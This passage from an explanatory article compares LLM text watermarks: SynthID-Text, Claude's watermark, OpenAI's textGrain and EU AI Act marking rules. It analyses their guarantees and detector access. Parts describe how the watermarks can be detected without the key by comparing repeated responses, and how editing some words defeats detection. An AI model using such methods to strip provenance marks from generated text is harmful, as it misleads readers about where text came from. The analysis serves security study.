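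A small excess of 1s is enough because each token has 30 bits. The shortest passage that Provatas and colleagues test has 60 scored tokens, or 1,800 bits, of which about 56 per cent must be 1. That threshold accounts for a search over about 16,000 possible passages in a sequence. For each model, their detector found the mark in all 3,088 marked sequences of 512 generated tokens.

### What the non-distortion theorem covers

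SynthID-Text's guarantee depends mainly on the last row of the table. If the mark bits are random, one layer leaves the average probability of every token unchanged. Each layer's bits are independent of the other layers' bits, so the same holds after 30 layers.

Extending this from one token to a whole response requires new random bits at every step. The sampler therefore records the contexts it has used and, when one repeats, draws the next token with ordinary randomness. All other choices use independent bits, so the complete response has exactly the model's distribution, averaged over keys. If a pseudorandom function replaces the random bits, the guarantee becomes computational.

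The history has a limited length. It holds 1,024 contexts in the implementation by Provatas and colleagues, which follows Google's published code. A longer response could repeat a context that has dropped out of the history, and the exact result would not cover that case.

The theorem also applies only to SynthID-Text's non-distortionary mode. Google DeepMind's 2024 paper in *Nature* describes a second, distortionary mode that makes the mark easier to detect but sacrifices some quality. Matches between three candidates, for instance, would distort the output. In the example, "yes" would win only 67.9 per cent of the time on average, because a common token often meets copies of itself and so gains less from holding several places in the match.

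The non-distortionary mode is distribution-preserving for single responses, which is one of the term's three meanings for text models. This guarantee is much weaker than IND$-CPA-style undetectability, which covers many responses under one key. Under a fixed key, a given context always has the same mark bits, so the sampler draws from the same altered distribution each time that context occurs.

For the choice between "yes" and "no", let v be the product of the two probabilities, which is 0.21 at the start. Averaged over the mark bits, a layer reduces v to v − v²/2, and after 30 layers the average of v is at most 0.051. Two answers drawn from the same altered distribution differ with probability 2v, so they agree at least 89 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for independent answers.

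Suppose an adversary asks each of 100 such questions twice, always telling the model to begin with the same words, and the sampler starts each response with an empty history. At least 89 pairs should match instead of 58, a difference of six standard deviations. Gloaguen and colleagues exploited this kind of dependence to detect SynthID-Text on an open model without the key.

Aaronson makes the same distinction between the two guarantees. He credits Christ, Gunn and Zamir with improving his scheme to achieve "true cryptographic indistinguishability", and groups Anthropic's watermark with his own earlier scheme.

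### What user ratings can show

Google DeepMind also tested SynthID-Text on part of Gemini's live traffic. Over nearly 20 million responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference between watermarked and unwatermarked responses. In a separate controlled study, people who compared the two kinds of answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

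With so many responses, the live test could detect very small changes in the average rating. If each group had ten million responses and users gave a thumbs-up to 1 per cent of them, a change of about 0.01 percentage points would have been statistically significant. The test is therefore good evidence that the watermark did not make Gemini's answers noticeably worse.

The user-rating test is much weaker evidence about the distribution of those answers. In the security games, it corresponds to a single adversary that outputs "marked" whenever a user gives a thumbs-up, whereas a proof of undetectability covers every efficient adversary. A watermark that always replaced "grey" with "overcast" might not change a single rating, yet it would be easy to detect by counting words.

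Ratings are also a poor way to detect dependence between responses, because a user normally rates one response without seeing what others received. If Gemini randomly drew one answer to a certain prompt and gave it to everyone who sent that prompt, the average rating over many prompts would hardly change.

OpenAI and Anthropic rely on similar evidence. OpenAI reports that watermarking did not change thumbs-down rates in ChatGPT and that its effect on benchmark scores was within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic found no effect on content, creativity or readability in internal tests. These results show whether watermarking makes the product worse, which is what most customers ask.

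### Anthropic's version

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced on 14 August that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. The company says the watermark changes the source of randomness but not the model's preferences between words, which is consistent with the non-distortionary mode. It has promised more detailed technical guidance. How well the single-response theorem describes Claude depends on details such as the length of the context history, and the effect across responses depends on how often Anthropic changes the key.

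Anthropic explains Claude's watermark with a board game in which players read their moves from the digits of pi, starting at a random digit, instead of rolling a die. The comparison makes the watermark look safer than it is, because the random starting point acts as a nonce and gives each game a different sequence of moves. In the watermark, as Anthropic describes it, the key and the preceding words determine the choice, with no fresh starting point for each response. In a closer analogy, players would look up each move in a secret table, according to the last few squares they had visited.

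Anthropic also says that another provider's AI would have a different key and might use a different method. Separate keys spare Claude's text the risks of a key shared between providers. The company says that neither the watermark nor its key contains anything that identifies a user or an organisation. This rules out a permanent key for each account.

In August, Anthropic promised to offer a detection API soon, which Aaronson took to mean that anyone would be able to test a text. By early December the API was in private preview. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the organisations that can apply, including regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Selected companies that must check their own Claude outputs can also get access. Anthropic plans to widen access but has given no date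 for opening the API to the public.

The same page lists 19 Claude models with text watermarks, some of them released well before the August announcement. Six of the older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes sampling settings such as temperature. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit watermarking to one region.

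### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI announced a different watermark, textGrain, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* on 5 October 2026. ChatGPT applies it to text for users in the EU, and API customers anywhere can switch it on. OpenAI says it developed textGrain to get more control than SynthID offers over the balance between detection and the variety of responses to the same prompt. A theorem that covers only a single response does not guarantee that variety.

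At each step, textGrain computes several adjusted versions of the model's probabilities, which average to the original distribution. The key selects one version, and the model draws a token from it with fresh randomness. Two responses with the same context can therefore still differ, unlike under Aaronson's rule, where the key and context determine the token.

*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes how OpenAI limits the adjustment. The sampler divides the vocabulary into blocks, and the key assigns a random score to each block in each version. The sampler then gives as much probability as it can to blocks with high scores, subject to an entropy budget. Under this budget, the key's information about the next token may not exceed, on average, a fraction β of the entropy of that choice. With β = 0, the key has no effect, so there is no watermark.

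For example, suppose β = 0.1 and the next word is either "yes" or "no", which are in different blocks. The budget allows one version to give "yes" a probability of 0.85 and another to give it 0.55, for an average of 0.70. But if the key selects the first version whenever a certain context occurs, 100 answers in that context should include about 85 instances of "yes" instead of 70, a difference of more than three standard deviations. The budget therefore makes repeated responses more varied, so an adversary needs more of them to detect the watermark, but it does not make them independent.

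Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that the added variety makes the watermark harder to detect. They consider texts of n tokens in which only a fraction n⁻ᵖ keeps the mark after editing. The uncertainty of each choice, meaning one minus the probability of the most likely token, shrinks as n⁻ᑫ. If the number of adjusted versions is fixed and β does not shrink, textGrain becomes reliably detectable in long texts only if p + q < ½. For Aaronson's rule, the condition is 2p + q < 1, which covers more cases. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, a good detector finds Aaronson's watermark in long enough texts, but no detector can find textGrain's.

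A simple sampler that sometimes follows Aaronson's rule and sometimes draws at random can avoid this loss. It preserves the average distribution and uses the same amount of entropy, yet it stays detectable in a case where textGrain does not. The limit in textGrain comes from dividing the choice among a fixed number of versions.

The analysis assumes that every scored position uses fresh keyed randomness. OpenAI's detector approximates this by scoring each context only the first time it appears in a text. This helps keep the false-alarm rate correct but does not affect what an adversary can learn by collecting many responses.

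Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that, at a target false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages on psychology and 95 per cent of 400-token passages. Detection was substantially worse on mathematical text. It fell to 17 per cent when a quarter of the words were changed. Any scheme that depends on recent tokens is vulnerable to such edits. For example, changing one token in four at random leaves only about 24 per cent of SynthID-Text's five-token windows intact.

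Detection also varies by language. In a test of the 24 official EU languages, OpenAI detected 69.0 per cent of texts in Spanish and 42.2 per cent in Romanian. OpenAI can strengthen the watermark where the signal is weak. A stronger setting presumably gives the key more influence over each choice, which would also make responses to the same prompt more alike.

OpenAI restricts its text detector to approved institutions, mainly in research. The first outside partners include John Thickstun, who helped design the distortion-free watermark of Kuditipudi and colleagues.

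### Google's public detector and the question of shared keys

SynthID detection is much more accessible for images, video and audio than for text. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced on 7 October that anyone could use a standalone website to check these media for SynthID marks. The website recognises content from Google's models and from partners, including OpenAI and NVIDIA. Google has kept text detection heavily restricted, which Aaronson considers a loss for teachers who want to know whether students are cheating with AI.

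No partner is known to have disclosed whether the companies share keys. The common website could work with either separate keys or a shared one. OpenAI describes its checking tool as detecting SynthID marks "originating from OpenAI" and warns developers that its checking API does not detect content from other companies' models, but both limits are also possible under either arrangement.

The proofs for keyed samplers could not settle whether these marks are secure, even if the partners published their key arrangements. SynthID for images shares a name with SynthID-Text but works differently. Google DeepMind trained one neural network to add a faint pattern to a finished picture and another to find it. The watermark does not use the diffusion model's random numbers, so a reduction has no cipher output to replace with random bits. For the same reason, the result for several providers with one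 key does not apply. Learning to recognise the pattern would not require solving any problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

The watermarks in use therefore have quite different guarantees:

| Watermark | Where providers use it | Who can test for it | What a distribution theorem covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | Gemini text | A restricted group | One response, averaged over keys, in the non-distortionary mode |
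| Anthropic's version | Claude text, worldwide | Eligible organisations | The same, if Anthropic uses that mode |
| textGrain | ChatGPT text in the EU, other text by choice | Approved institutions | Each new choice, averaged over the adjusted versions |
| SynthID for images | Google's images and those of partners | Anyone | Nothing, since the mark is not part of the sampling |

### What EU law requires

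Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced text watermarks to comply with Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable way. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* gives 2 December as the deadline for older models.

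The European Commission published a Code of Practice in June to help companies comply. Commission guidance describes the Code as voluntary, and Anthropic counts around 190 signatories. According to the law firm PLMJ, the Code's main forms of marking are digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark that is difficult to remove. The Code does not require watermarks in text shorter than 200 tokens or in code snippets, which usually have too little entropy for a watermark.

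In a study of text marking from May 2026, the European Commission (2026) spelled out what the criteria mean:

- **Effectiveness** is how well a technique separates AI-generated text from human writing.
- **Robustness** covers the maturity of the technique and its resistance to editing.
- **Reliability** is how consistently the technique works across uses and subjects, and how hard the mark is to learn and forge.
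- **Accessibility** is how easily people can check for the mark and interpret the result.
- **Interoperability** is whether one approach to detection could work for every provider.

None of these criteria requires a proof that marked and unmarked outputs are indistinguishable. "Imperceptible" concerns what people notice, while undetectability also requires that software without the secret key can't detect the watermark. A watermark that favours certain words could in principle comply, even if anyone could discover the bias by counting how often those words appear.

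Reliability is closest to the cryptographic goals, and a proof of undetectability would help meet part of it. If no efficient adversary can distinguish marked outputs from ordinary ones, none can learn a recognisable pattern from the marked ones. But the proof would not show that the mark is hard to forge.

The Code's treatment of logging also shows that it was written with different priorities from the proofs. A provider could store a fingerprint of every response and compare later texts with the log. This wouldn't change the sampler, so responses would keep exactly their original distribution, and no adversary could tell them from unlogged responses, however many it saw. PLMJ notes that the Code nevertheless treats logging and fingerprinting as insufficient on their own.

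Anthropic and OpenAI have interpreted the Code's commitments on detectors differently. Anthropic accepts applications for access from regulators, journalists and civil society groups, whereas OpenAI considers mainly research and academic institutions. OpenAI says it is cautious because the detector may miss watermarks or raise false alarms. Restricting access also makes it harder for attackers to use the detector's answers to remove a watermark.

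It also means that most people who receive a text cannot check it for a watermark. In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026), Aaronson said he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools.
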